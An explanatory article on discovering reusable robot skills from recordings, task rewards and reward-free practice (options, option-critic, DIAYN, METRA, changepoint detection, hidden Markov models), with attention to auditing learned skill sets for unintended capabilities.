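# Discovering Reusable Robot Skills Without Labels, and Auditing What Was Learned

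## What a discovered skill is and what an audit must show

Robot skill discovery is a branch of machine learning that looks for reusable units of movement in a robot's recorded experience. People often teach a robot arm by steering it through chores while a computer records what the arm senses and does. The recordings are long streams of numbers, with no marks showing where one activity ends and the next begins. A discovery method cuts the streams into pieces, groups similar pieces and trains a controller for each group, so that the robot can repeat the movement in a task nobody demonstrated.

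Discovering skills without labels is appealing partly because it saves labour. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) points out that skills are hard to mark by hand in a recording. The other appeal is that skills can be reused. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares them to functions in a software library. A programmer can call a function without needing to know how it works inside, and can combine several to solve problems the library's author never considered.

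When no person chooses the skills, the drawback is that no one knows in advance what the set contains. An audit is an inspection that tries to determine what a skill set can do, including what its makers did not intend.

### A kitchen, an arm and some recordings

People might spend many hours steering a robot arm through kitchen chores, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle and flipping a light switch, in various orders, without labeling which part of the recording shows which chore. *Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar kitchen in simulation, and a good deal of later research uses it. The simulated kitchen also has burner knobs, hinged cabinets and a sliding cabinet door. People operated the arm through virtual reality and produced 400 recordings, each covering work on four of the objects.

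Each recording is a trajectory, which consists of the state *s* (what the robot sensed) and the action *a* (what it did) at every time step of one episode. In this kitchen, a state is 30 numbers giving the positions of the arm and the objects, and an action is nine numbers giving joint speeds. A segment is an unbroken stretch of a trajectory treated as one piece of behaviour, such as the first fifty steps, in which the microwave door opens. A skill is a recurring unit of behaviour that the robot can run again in a new situation.

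To get from segments to a skill, the robot needs a policy, written π(*a* | *s*). A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The simplest way to obtain one is behaviour cloning, which trains the network on the recorded pairs of state and action to maximise the average of log π(*a* | *s*). The network therefore learns to give high probability to whatever the person did in each recorded state.

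A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state. When a policy copies recordings, its errors accumulate over a rollout, because a slightly wrong action puts the arm in a state that no recording contains and the next action is a little worse. Gupta and colleagues tested policies on tasks involving four objects in a single rollout. Plain behaviour cloning, with the goal given as an extra input, succeeded with all four in 7.6% of attempts. A two-level version, in which one network set a new subgoal every 30 steps for another to reach, succeeded in 21.7%.

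So breaking long tasks up helps, but the better method used fixed windows rather than splitting tasks at meaningful points. Gupta and colleagues also tried starting a new segment whenever a named object moved more than a set distance, which is close to how a person would divide the recording. After further practice by trial and error, that version did worse than the fixed windows. They attributed this to its longer segments, which made exploration harder. The segments that best help an algorithm learn may not be the easiest for a person to understand.

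### From a segment to an option

Suppose a method has extracted a fifty-step segment in which a robot opens a microwave. The segment records one event. A robot that replays the same joint speeds will open the door if everything is exactly where it was during the recording. If the microwave has moved five centimetres to the left, the gripper will miss the handle. Gupta and colleagues tested a baseline of roughly this kind, which found the most relevant demonstration and replayed its actions regardless of the current state. Policies that reacted to the current state did significantly better.

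The segment also gives no rule for when to start or when to stop. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has had a formal way to supply the missing parts since Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple ⟨*I*, π, β⟩:

- *I*, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that chooses actions while the option runs.
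- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example was opening a door, and it applies to the microwave with little change. *I* contains the states in which the door is not yet fully open, the handle is within reach, and the gripper is either empty or already holding the handle. π reaches for the handle, grasps it and pulls. β(*s*) is 1 once the door has swung past, say, 60 degrees, or if the state leaves *I*, for instance because a person slides the microwave out of reach. Otherwise it is 0.

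The definition needs the clause about already holding the handle. For options that decide only on the current state, Sutton and colleagues assume that an option can start in any state where it might continue: {*s* : β(*s*) < 1} ⊆ *I*. If *I* required an empty gripper, the option would leave its own initiation set as soon as it grasped the door. This mistake is easy to make from recordings, because every microwave segment begins with a shut door and an empty hand.

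A higher-level controller picks the option in a state that belongs to *I*. π then chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the option stops with the probability that β gives for that state. If it doesn't stop, π chooses another action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) follows the usual arrangement, in which only β or the end of the episode can stop the option.

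Small errors in β therefore matter. *Learning and Retrieval from Prior Data for Skill-based Imitation Learning* (2022) reports that one four-chore sequence in the kitchen data takes 194 steps on average, so a chore takes about fifty. If training leaves β at 0.01 where it should be 0, the chance of getting through fifty steps without stopping is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, so about four attempts in ten end with the door half open. If β is too low when the option should stop, the arm keeps pulling at a door that is already open. A time limit would stop this, but the current state does not show how long the option has been running, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose decisions depend on everything that has happened since they began.

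Not every method keeps all three parts. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) lets every option start from any state, so the controller must determine when a skill is appropriate. *NBDI* (2025), which extracts skills from demonstrations not recorded for any particular task, treats a suitable initiation set and termination condition as crucial to performance. In robotics, the initiation set is usually interpreted practically. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) equates it with a skill's preconditions, the circumstances in which the skill can succeed.

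An option can succeed at its task and still cause harm. One that opens the microwave but knocks a glass off the counter can have the same *I* and β as one that opens it cleanly, so an audit has to examine π to tell them apart.

### What "unsupervised" leaves out, and what people still supply

"Unsupervised" usually means that nobody marks segment boundaries, names the skills or supplies rewards. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) also does without recorded actions. Its method uses only images, taken from Minecraft and a simpler game modelled on it, but it still depends on a fair number of human decisions.

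People choose the maximum number of skills, *K*, the features (the numbers that represent each image), and the recordings. The Minecraft set, for example, consists of 500 successful episodes, each stopped once the player had collected two blocks of stone. To score the results, Harvey and colleagues wrote programs that label each stretch of play from interaction logs and changes in the player's inventory, and they acknowledge that these "ground truth" labels are not universal truths. They prepared one set of labels with 44 skills and another with 14 for the same Minecraft recordings, and neither is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues note that the field has no settled account of what good structure would be, so theory does not determine the number of skills either.

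In the kitchen, the choice of sensors affects safety. The 30 numbers record where things are but not whether the kettle has water in it. Neither a method that learns from these numbers nor an auditor who has only them can distinguish moving a full kettle from moving an empty one.

The choice of recordings matters just as much. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) observes that a method working from a fixed archive cannot try things out and correct itself, so it depends entirely on the quality and coverage of its recordings. Two of the kitchen datasets in *D4RL* (2020), a widely used benchmark collection, include chores unrelated to the goal. Because discovery methods pick out recurring behavior, recordings in which people repeatedly turn on a burner will probably produce a burner skill, whether or not anyone wanted one.

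### Three levels of unintended capability

An unintended capability is something the learned skills can make the robot do, alone or in sequence, that nobody asked for and the task does not need.

An unwanted behavior, such as turning on a burner, might show up in a list if it is a separate skill, but it would be harder to spot if it were mixed into another skill. Moving the kettle and turning a burner knob both take the hand to the stove, so a method might group some of each under one skill code, the number or vector that tells the policy which skill to run. A person who watches ten rollouts, sees the kettle move in all of them and labels the skill "move the kettle" would miss the knob-turning.

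Running a skill outside the situations it was learned in can also show what it is capable of. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, tested this in the simulated kitchen, using microwave demonstrations in which the sliding cabinet was always open. When they closed the cabinet at test time, a policy trained on the unmodified recordings could no longer open the microwave, even though the cabinet doesn't affect it. In a broader test on the full dataset, they randomized the states of the other objects, and a policy trained the same way opened the microwave in about 1% of trials and moved the kettle in 7%. Their method creates extra training examples by swapping in the states of objects that the arm wasn't affecting. This raised the success rates to 75% and 81%, though those for the light switch and the hinged cabinet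 stayed at or near zero.

An audit needs to show where the arm went, but a success rate only measures how often the skill did its job. Even a failed rollout moves a motorised arm through a kitchen for a few seconds.

The remaining level is the chain of skills. "Move the kettle to the stove" is harmless, and "turn on the burner" usually is too, but running one after the other with an empty kettle is a fire risk. The options framework already supports chaining. Sutton and colleagues define the composition of options *a* and *b* as running *a* until it stops and then running *b*, skipping *b* if *a* stops outside *b*'s initiation set. That check is the only safeguard in the definition, and it has no effect in a system where every option can start anywhere.

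*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine language models handle hazards of this sort, using written descriptions of household scenes. The same action could be safe or dangerous depending on its surroundings. For example, starting a microwave is dangerous if there is a metal spoon inside. When asked about one action at a time, the best model was right in 92.6% of cases. The models then had to write whole plans for scenes with an average of a dozen hazards, some of which came from leaving things in a bad state afterwards, such as a burner still on. One model finished the task safely 78% of the time, and the other eight did so less than 65% of the time.

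The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a plan also has to accomplish the task. The drop could also occur without any special weakness at planning, since a judge who is right 92.6% of the time would get past twelve independent hazards only about 40% of the time. The test used hand-written actions rather than discovered skills, but the same arithmetic applies to any skill set, so high scores on individual skills are weak evidence about how sequences of them will perform.

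### What an audit has to answer

An audit must show whether its inventory of skills is complete. With *K* numbered skills, an auditor can at least run each one, but when the skill code is a vector of continuous values, the auditor can only sample from the space of codes. In either case, chains of skills are hard to cover because there are so many possible orders. The kitchen recordings cover seven chores, and a robot can do four different ones in 840 different orders. Gupta and colleagues scored their policies on 17 combined goals, which is reasonable for measuring performance but far too few for an inventory.

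An audit must show whether each label matches what the skill does. Klissarov and colleagues hope that skills could make a robot's decisions readable, with steps like "reach the stairs" in place of joint forces, though they add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. A false name is worse than a bare number because people will act on the name. Names tend to come from outcomes. In the kitchen, a chore counts as done when the object ends up close enough to its target position, so a skill labelled "opens the microwave" can pass that test every time even if the label leaves out other things the arm did on the way.

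An audit must show that its tests cover the situations in which the robot will be used. In the closed-cabinet experiment, the kettle task began from a layout that matched the training recordings, and every method in the comparison could solve it. An auditor who ran only that test would have approved policies that couldn't open a microwave next to a closed cabinet. Auditors can't test every situation. Seven objects with two positions each make 128 layouts, even before varying the arm's starting position or the kettle's contents, and the scenes in *CAPSafe* hold 96 objects on average. The auditor therefore has to test a sample of situations and argue that it resembles the kitchen where the robot will work.

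## Choosing recordings, rewards or free practice as the source of skills

A robot that learns from recordings of people doing kitchen chores will mostly learn what those people did, while one that learns by trial and error, with or without a task, can learn movements that no person has shown it. An auditor who knows where the skills came from therefore has some idea where to look for unexpected behavior.

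Klissarov and colleagues sort discovery methods by whether their data comes from the agent's own experience, stored datasets, or large pretrained models such as language models, which bring in outside knowledge. For an audit, it helps to split the agent's own experience into practice for a task reward and practice without one, because the two go wrong in different ways, even on the same robot.

### Skills cut from recordings

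Recordings take human time because somebody has to steer the arm, and recording wears the arm about as much as doing the chores would. The learning can then happen on a computer with the robot switched off.

The usual way to learn skills from recordings is behaviour cloning with a skill code *z* as an extra input. The network scores well by reproducing what the person did, useful or not. If the person always nudged the kettle aside on the way to the light switch, the robot learns to nudge the kettle as part of its light-switch skill.

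An auditor can find the nudge in the recordings, but gaps in them are harder to find. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill, which saves a robot from learning the motor control but may fail on a stuck door that needs an odd push and jiggle. An auditor could not discover this from recordings in which every door swung freely.

### Options learned from a task reward

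The options framework was originally a way to use skills, which it calls options, and did not specify where they come from. When Sutton and colleagues tested it in 1999 on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, they wrote the options by hand, each taking the agent to a doorway. They showed that adding options to a problem turns it into a semi-Markov decision process, in which a single decision can last any number of steps. A planner can treat an option such as "open the microwave" as one move if it has estimates of how much reward the option will collect and where it will end. The standard algorithms for learning and planning then still apply.

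Early skill discovery methods mostly looked for subgoals, meaning states worth reaching, and trained a policy to reach each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) point out in *The Option-Critic Architecture* that learning to reach one subgoal can take as much training as solving the whole task.

Skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, finds subgoals by working backwards from the task's goal. The agent first learns an option that ends at the goal. From successful and failed attempts, it learns which states the option works from, and these become the option's initiation set. The agent then learns a new option that ends in that set, and repeats the process until the chain reaches the agent's starting point. In the kitchen, the last option might slide the kettle the final few centimetres onto the burner, and the one before it would end with the kettle in the gripper near the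 stove. A person can understand each option's ending because it is where the next option can start. However, Bacon and colleagues note that the agent had to wait ten episodes before it could use a new option.

Bacon and colleagues' own method, option-critic, doesn't use subgoals. A person chooses the number of options, and the agent uses the task reward to learn each option's policy, its stopping probabilities and the controller that picks among the options. Every option can start in any state, which they call perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work.

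The agent uses two estimates to decide when an option should stop. *Q*(*s*, *o*) is the future reward it expects from state *s* if it continues with option *o*, and *V*(*s*) is the future reward it expects if it chooses again among its options. The advantage of continuing is *A*(*s*, *o*) = *Q*(*s*, *o*) − *V*(*s*). Learning lowers the stopping probability β(*s*) where *A* is positive and raises it where *A* is negative. For example, if choosing again has an expected reward of 8, a reach for the microwave handle becomes less likely to stop when continuing has an expected reward of 10, and more likely to stop when it has one of 7.

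Bacon and colleagues tested this in the four rooms by moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two learners without options. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked them as important. They also trained it on four Atari games with eight options each, and in three of them it beat DQN, an earlier system that chooses single actions. In a smaller run on the submarine game Seaquest with only two options, one option moved the submarine up and the other moved it down, a result they describe as easy to interpret.

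### Why options shrink to nothing or swallow the task

Bacon and colleagues found that the stopping rule tends to shorten options as training goes on. They expected this, because an agent can in theory solve any such task optimally by choosing one action at a time. The task reward alone gives it no reason to keep long options.

For example, suppose the controller always picks the option with the highest estimate, and the two available options are worth 10 and 9. Then *V* is 10, so the better option has an advantage of 0 and the other has −1. No option can have a positive advantage, so learning can raise β but never lower it. Errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because an error that makes the current option look slightly worse raises β, while the opposite error brings the advantage back to 0 at best. Eventually, options may stop after every step. "Option 3" would then label only the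 single action the arm takes next, and a person would have no behaviour to watch or name.

Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to the advantage, which favors continuing an option that is close to the best one. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) explained the reason for this fix in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes computation, so they penalize the agent by η each time an option stops. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, and the agent discounts future reward by a factor γ per step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step (κ = 0) and about 0.03η for one that lasts fifty steps on average (κ = 0.98).

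The opposite failure is an option that grows until it does the whole task. A large η encourages this because the penalty for stopping outweighs any benefit. It can also happen without a penalty. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) observe in *Diversity is All You Need* that a controller trained together with its options avoids the ones that are currently bad, so those options get no practice and stay bad. One flexible policy can then end up handling everything while the others go unused. Task performance won't reveal this problem or options that last a single step, because an agent with either may still get an excellent score. An auditor should ask for a log of which options ran and for how long.

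Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, tried to avoid both failures by letting the switching cost vary with the situation. The target cost is the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. For example, if the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative is worth 9, the target cost is 1. The agent can't learn this cost by maximising its return, because a cost of zero always gives the highest return. A separate training objective therefore fits the cost to the target.

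Ammoura and colleagues tested their agent on Pinball, a simulation in which the agent guides a ball around obstacles to a target. After 250 episodes they moved the target. In the next ten episodes, their agent succeeded 52% of the time, against 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. This is a large difference across ten training runs per method, but they call their conclusions descriptive, and Pinball is very different from a robot working in a kitchen. The study still shows that researchers were trying to solve the shrinking problem ten years after option-critic.

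Even options of a sensible length won't reflect anything the reward leaves out. An arm may receive the same reward for reaching the microwave whether or not it knocks a glass off the counter on the way. Trial and error also produces many bad attempts, and each one causes some wear on a physical arm.

### Free practice and the DIAYN reward

Reward-free skill discovery trains a robot without a task. "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN), by Eysenbach and colleagues, describes one such method. At the start of each episode, the computer draws a random skill code *z*, which the policy keeps until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the code from each state the robot reaches. The robot receives a higher reward when the prediction is good, so different codes come to produce different behaviour.

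The reward comes from information theory. Eysenbach and colleagues want the states *S* to reveal as much as possible about the code *Z*, which means maximising their mutual information:

*I*(*S*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *S*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees a state, and *H*(*Z* | *S*) is the uncertainty left afterwards. Both are averages of logarithms, with *H*(*Z*) = −E[log *p*(*z*)] and *H*(*Z* | *S*) = −E[log *p*(*z* | *s*)]. Substituting them gives:

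*I*(*S*; *Z*) = E[log *p*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)]

Nobody can compute *p*(*z* | *s*) exactly, since that would require adding up every state each skill might visit. The discriminator's guess *q*(*z* | *s*) takes its place. On average, no guesser can score a higher log probability than the true *p*(*z* | *s*), so the substitution gives a lower bound, and raising the bound pushes the mutual information up. The robot receives the quantity inside the average as its reward at every step:

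*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so *p*(*z*) is 0.25, and the discriminator gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. The reward is ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. If that probability is 0.25, which is chance level, the reward is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. If it is 1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, only 0.11 more than at 0.9.

The 1.28 is the same whether the robot is walking or falling over, because toppling left and toppling right are as easy to tell apart as walking left and walking right. Toppling is also much easier to learn. Eysenbach and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in simulation. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in many curves, though never in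 a straight line.

When all skills are equally likely, the term −log *p*(*z*) is a constant and does not help distinguish them. Eysenbach and colleagues keep it because log *q* is never above zero. Without the constant, the robot could only lose reward as time passed, so its best plan would be to end the episode as soon as possible, for example by falling over if a fall ends it.

DIAYN also adds a bonus for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly can stay recognisable only if it keeps well away from the states other skills visit, so the bonus spreads the skills out. But the discriminator receives only states, not actions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of an arm holding a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an observer can't tell how hard the gripper squeezes. As long as the force doesn't affect the recorded state, the bonus rewards varying it, which could break a fragile cup.

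The skills were still useful. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a controller that chose a new skill every ten steps to get the half-cheetah over hurdles, and every 100 steps to walk the ant through a series of waypoints. On both tasks it beat methods that learned without the skills. The skills are very simple options, since they can start in any state and end after a fixed number of steps.

### How METRA rewards distance

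*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) explains why methods like DIAYN often learn simple, static behaviour. Mutual information depends on whether two skills can be told apart, not on how much they differ, so a robot can collect nearly all the reward by holding a slightly different pose for each code.

METRA therefore rewards distance. A network φ turns each state into a point in a small space, which has two dimensions for the simulated ant. When the robot moves from state *s* to the next state *s*′, it earns:

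*r* = (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*))·*z*

If *z* has length 1, this is the distance the point travelled in the direction of *z*. The reward is the full length of the step when the point moves straight along *z*, and zero when it moves at right angles to *z*.

This formula alone would be easy to exploit, because φ could stretch the space until a tiny movement covered a large distance. Training therefore caps the distance between φ(*s*) and φ(*s*′) at 1 for any two states one step apart. If the robot can get from one state to another in *n* steps, their points can be at most *n* apart.

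Over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, and the total reward is (φ(final state) − φ(first state))·*z*. In a 200-step episode, a robot that topples over in ten steps and then lies still can earn at most 10, while one that keeps walking can earn up to 200. Under the DIAYN reward, both could earn 1.28 at every step.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots, including the kitchen arm. METRA was the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around in varied ways from camera images alone. The floors in those two tests were coloured so that the images showed where the robot was.

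In the kitchen, the researchers trained 24 skills from images alone, with no recordings and no task, and then counted how many of six preset chores the skills happened to complete. A researcher may be pleased when free practice produces a skill that opens a cabinet, but an auditor would record it as an unintended capability because nobody asked for it.

METRA's reward depends on how long it takes to get from one state to another and doesn't account for safety. Park and colleagues also got backflips and static postures when they used numbered skills instead of continuous codes. An operator can pick a goal state *g* and compute a code that heads towards it by taking the direction from φ(*s*) to φ(*g*). This requires no further training, so an auditor who relies on a list of tested codes could miss many of the places the robot can go.

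### Four-legged robots and humanoids since 2025

Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained 100 skills for the Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel and used the DIAYN reward with varied discriminator inputs. To measure variety, they ran each skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each speed and tilt measurement into 50 bins, and calculated the share of bins the skills reached.

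| What the discriminator sees | Share of bins reached |
|---|---|
| Speed and turning speed | 42.9% |
| The same, plus tilt | 49.6% |
| All of that, plus joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| Everything, divided among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The single discriminator given everything as input produced the least variety. Its reward rose the fastest, so anyone judging by the training curve alone would have picked it as the best version. But in most of its skills, the robot stood still in a different pose. The formula predicts this because, with 100 equally likely skills, a robot frozen in a recognisable pose can earn up to ln 100, or about 4.6, at every step.

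The measure slightly undervalues it, because the bins ignore joint angles and so give no credit for varied poses. But a robot that only poses can't go anywhere. Using three discriminators, one each for speeds, tilt and joints, reduces the reward for posing, because a skill that holds the robot still can be recognised from its joint angles but not from its speeds. The 18.3% improvement that Cui and colleagues report is relative to the best single discriminator's 49.6%, so the absolute gain is about nine percentage points.

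The robot's practice was also only partly free. The robot lost reward for collisions, high motor torque, jerky actions and bouncing up and down, and people chose these penalties and their weights, as well as what each discriminator would see. Cui and colleagues then ran the skills on a physical A1 and describe them as reliable there, but give no success rates.

Free practice gets much harder as the number of joints grows. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran METRA on a simulated humanoid with 359 observation values and 69 joint controls. Its arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and more or less at random. Most of the ways such a body can move are useless, and rewarding skills for being different from one another doesn't help find the few useful ones.

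Their solution combines free practice with recordings. It uses 20 recorded human motions of five kinds: walking, running, sidestepping, moving backward and punching. Before any practice, a network learns to assign each body state a direction on a sphere, so that states from the same recording get the same direction and states from different recordings get directions that are far apart. This network then acts as the discriminator in the DIAYN reward, which becomes *C* + κ μ(*s*)·*z*, where μ(*s*) is the direction for state *s*, and *C* and κ are constants (this κ is unrelated to the probability of continuing an option). If *z* is the direction of a running recording, the reward is highest when the robot runs as the person did. Some practice episodes set *z* to the direction of a recording, and others set it to a random direction, which leads to new skills.

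Rho and colleagues generated 500 runs for each recorded motion and measured how far the runs' statistics were from the recording's, with zero as a perfect match. For running, their method scored 9.4, DIAYN 132.0 and METRA 140.3. DIAYN and METRA were bound to do badly on this measure because they had never seen the recordings, even though Rho and colleagues tried 500 codes for each and kept the closest match. Practice without recordings didn't produce anything like human running, but the scores don't measure how many other behaviours it produced.

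Rho and colleagues also tried building their method on METRA but ran into a problem with walking. Their humanoid senses its own body but not its position in the room, so a full stride returns it to nearly the same state. METRA's total reward depends only on the first and last states, so it falls to nearly zero however far the robot has walked. Adding position to the state didn't solve this, because position then dominated the space and the policy neglected everything else. Park and colleagues had avoided this problem in their image-based tests with the coloured floors.

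The skills that were not in the recordings matter most for an audit. The recordings include a single sidestep, to the right, and a punch at one fixed target, but the trained robot could sidestep in many directions and punch at a variety of positions. An auditor who watched all 20 recordings would have seen no sign that the robot could aim. An operator can get near-copies of a recording by choosing codes close to a recorded direction, but the policy can still run the other codes.

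The extra range can also be useful. In one test, the humanoid had to reach goals in a 20-by-20-metre arena while moving only backward, although no backward recording included a turn. With the new method, it took long detours to keep moving backward, whereas with CALM, which only imitates recordings, it eventually ran forward.

### The three sources side by side

None of these experiments compares all three sources on one robot, so the entries on wear and naming are judgements based on how the methods work. Simulation removes most of the wear, but only for behaviour that carries over to the physical robot. Methods that mix sources have the risks of each. For example, Rho and colleagues' humanoid can reproduce a demonstrator's habits and also do things no demonstrator did.

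| Source | Data needed | Robot wear | Likely unintended behaviour | Ease of naming the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Many hours of people steering the robot | Low: mostly the teaching sessions | Demonstrators' habits; unpredictable movement in situations nobody recorded | Fairly easy, because a person can watch the segments behind each skill |
| Task reward | A reward that a computer can score, and many attempts | High on a physical robot | Side effects that the reward ignores | Easy with a few distinct options; close to impossible if options last one step |
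| Free practice | No demonstrations or task, but a choice of sensors and a very large number of attempts | Highest on a physical robot, because practice includes falls and random movement | Falls, flips, frozen poses and chores nobody asked for | Hard: someone has to watch every skill, and continuous codes can't all be listed |

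## Cutting a recording into segments

When a robot practises with one skill code per episode, each episode is already a segment. Recordings of a person steering an arm through several chores aren't divided this way, and where a method cuts them depends heavily on which measurements it uses as features.

### Features decide what counts as a change

Where a method places the boundary between two segments can depend on which signal it uses. When a gripper closes on a kettle's handle, the reading from a force sensor in the fingers jumps at once, but the arm's joint angles barely change because the arm has already stopped. The kettle's position changes a little later, when the arm lifts it. An image embedding, the list of numbers a neural network computes from a camera picture, can change with anything in view, including a person walking past or a cloud covering the sun.

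The most natural place to cut a recording is probably where contact begins or ends. Kroemer and colleagues describe manipulation as a series of modes. Motion is smooth within a mode, but the rules governing it change abruptly between modes, often when the robot touches or releases an object. A gripper one millimetre from a kettle's handle has almost the same joint angles as one touching it, but it can't move the kettle.

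Contact and object motion don't capture all behaviour, though. Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, in *Learning Grounded Finite-State Representations from Unstructured Demonstrations*, discuss an earlier method that cut recordings according to which objects moved with the hand. That method couldn't describe gestures such as waving, which move no object.

People usually choose features with some behaviour already in mind. In *Joint modeling of multiple time series via the beta process*, Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014) segmented recordings of people exercising. The recordings had 62 measurements of the body, and they kept the 12, including shoulder and knee angles, that they considered most informative about large movements. They kept no finger angles, so a method using those 12 could tell a squat from a jog but not pointing from grasping.

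### Changepoint detection

Changepoint detection assumes that a simple description fits each segment and stops fitting at the boundary. In the simplest version, the description is a single constant value:

1. For any candidate segment, take the average of its values and add up the squared distances from that average.
2. Add these errors over all segments, plus a fixed penalty for every cut.
3. Choose the cuts with the lowest total.

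Without a penalty for cutting, cutting wherever the value changes would give the lowest error. Suppose a sensor records 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. The average is 2.75, and the total squared error around it is 41.5. Cutting after the fourth value gives two segments with averages of 0.5 and 5 and reduces the total error to 1. Cutting again after the second value reduces it to 0.

| Cuts | Squared error | Total with a penalty of 5 per cut |
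|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| After the fourth value | 1 | 6 |
| After the second and fourth values | 0 | 10 |

The first cut saves 40.5 and the second saves 1, so any penalty between 1 and 40.5 gives two segments. A penalty below 1 gives three, and one above 40.5 leaves the recording whole. The data can't show whether the step from 0 to 1 matters, since it could be sensor drift or the gripper touching a glass.

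A computer can find the best way to cut a long recording without trying every combination of cuts, which would take too long. The best way to cut the first *t* values consists of a last segment and the best way to cut everything before it, so the computer works forward through the recording, storing the best total up to each point. For a typical 194-step kitchen recording, it scores 18,915 segments instead of trying 2¹⁹³ combinations.

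The units also affect the segmentation. If the sensor reported millimetres instead of centimetres, every squared error would be 100 times larger, and a penalty of 5 would produce three segments instead of two. With several sensors, the one with the largest numbers would have the most influence on the cuts. Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues (2012), in *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations*, rescaled every measurement so that its step-to-step changes had a variance of 1, though they used a different segmentation method.

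The typical failure is splitting a steady movement into flat steps. A hand moving at constant speed might produce 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. With the same penalty of 5, three segments give the lowest total, 14.5, although the hand's speed doesn't change at either boundary. Fitting a sloping line to each segment would fix this example, but a curved movement would still be split unnecessarily.

Constructing Skill Trees, which Konidaris, Kuindersma and colleagues introduced in 2010, was an early use of changepoint detection for robot skills. It fits each segment with a regression that predicts future reward from the state, and cuts where that regression stops fitting. It also assumes that a segment ends with a fixed probability *p* at every step, which works like a log-probability penalty of ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) per cut. For an expected segment length of 50 steps, *p* is 0.02 and the penalty is about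 3.9.

When the algorithm cuts a second recording, it favours cuts near those in the first. It then compares the two recordings segment by segment, starting from the end. If one skill describes both final segments as well as two separate skills would, the algorithm merges them and moves to the preceding pair. It stops when a pair doesn't match. This produces a tree whose branches are different ways of reaching one goal. Researchers used the algorithm on human demonstrations in Pinball, the simulation with a ball and obstacles, and on a mobile robot with an arm.

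The method needs recordings with a known reward and a shared goal, and kitchen recordings of mixed chores have neither. Niekum and colleagues add that it can't use repeated skills to help decide where to cut. If the arm opens the microwave twice in one recording, the method can't use the first opening to help identify the second.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model labels every moment of a recording, so the same movement can receive the same label each time it occurs. Segment boundaries fall where the label changes. The model assumes that the next label depends only on the current one, and that each label has its own characteristic measurements.

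In the basic version, the measurements under one label are independent of each other. This is a poor description of a moving arm, whose position now depends on where it was a tenth of a second ago. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process*, therefore use autoregressive dynamics, in which each label has its own rule for getting from recent measurements to the next one:

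*y*ₜ = *A*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *A*ᵣ*y*ₜ₋ᵣ + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the list of measurements at time *t*, *r* is the number of past time steps used, and *e*ₜ is random noise. Each label has its own matrices *A* and its own noise level. A reach might halve the hand's distance from the handle at every step, giving 40, 20, 10 and 5 centimetres. With one measurement and *r* = 1, this reach has *A* = 0.5, while a hand holding still has *A* = 1. If the hand was at 10 centimetres and is now at 5.2, reaching is the better label. The rule describes how the hand moves, so the same label can fit reaches of different lengths.

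The computer starts without the rules or the labels. In outline, it assigns tentative labels, fits a rule to the moments that share each label, relabels the recording using those rules, and repeats.

A model can switch labels far too often. If it has five labels and gives them equal weight at every step, the expected probability of keeping the current label is 0.2, and a label kept with that probability lasts 1.25 steps on average. Fox and colleagues add a constant κ to the weight of the current label. If each of the *K* labels starts with weight γ, the expected probability of keeping the current one becomes (γ + κ)/(*K*γ + κ). With γ = 1, κ = 95 and *K* = 5, this probability is 0.96, at which a label lasts 25 steps on average, or 2.5 seconds at ten readings a second.

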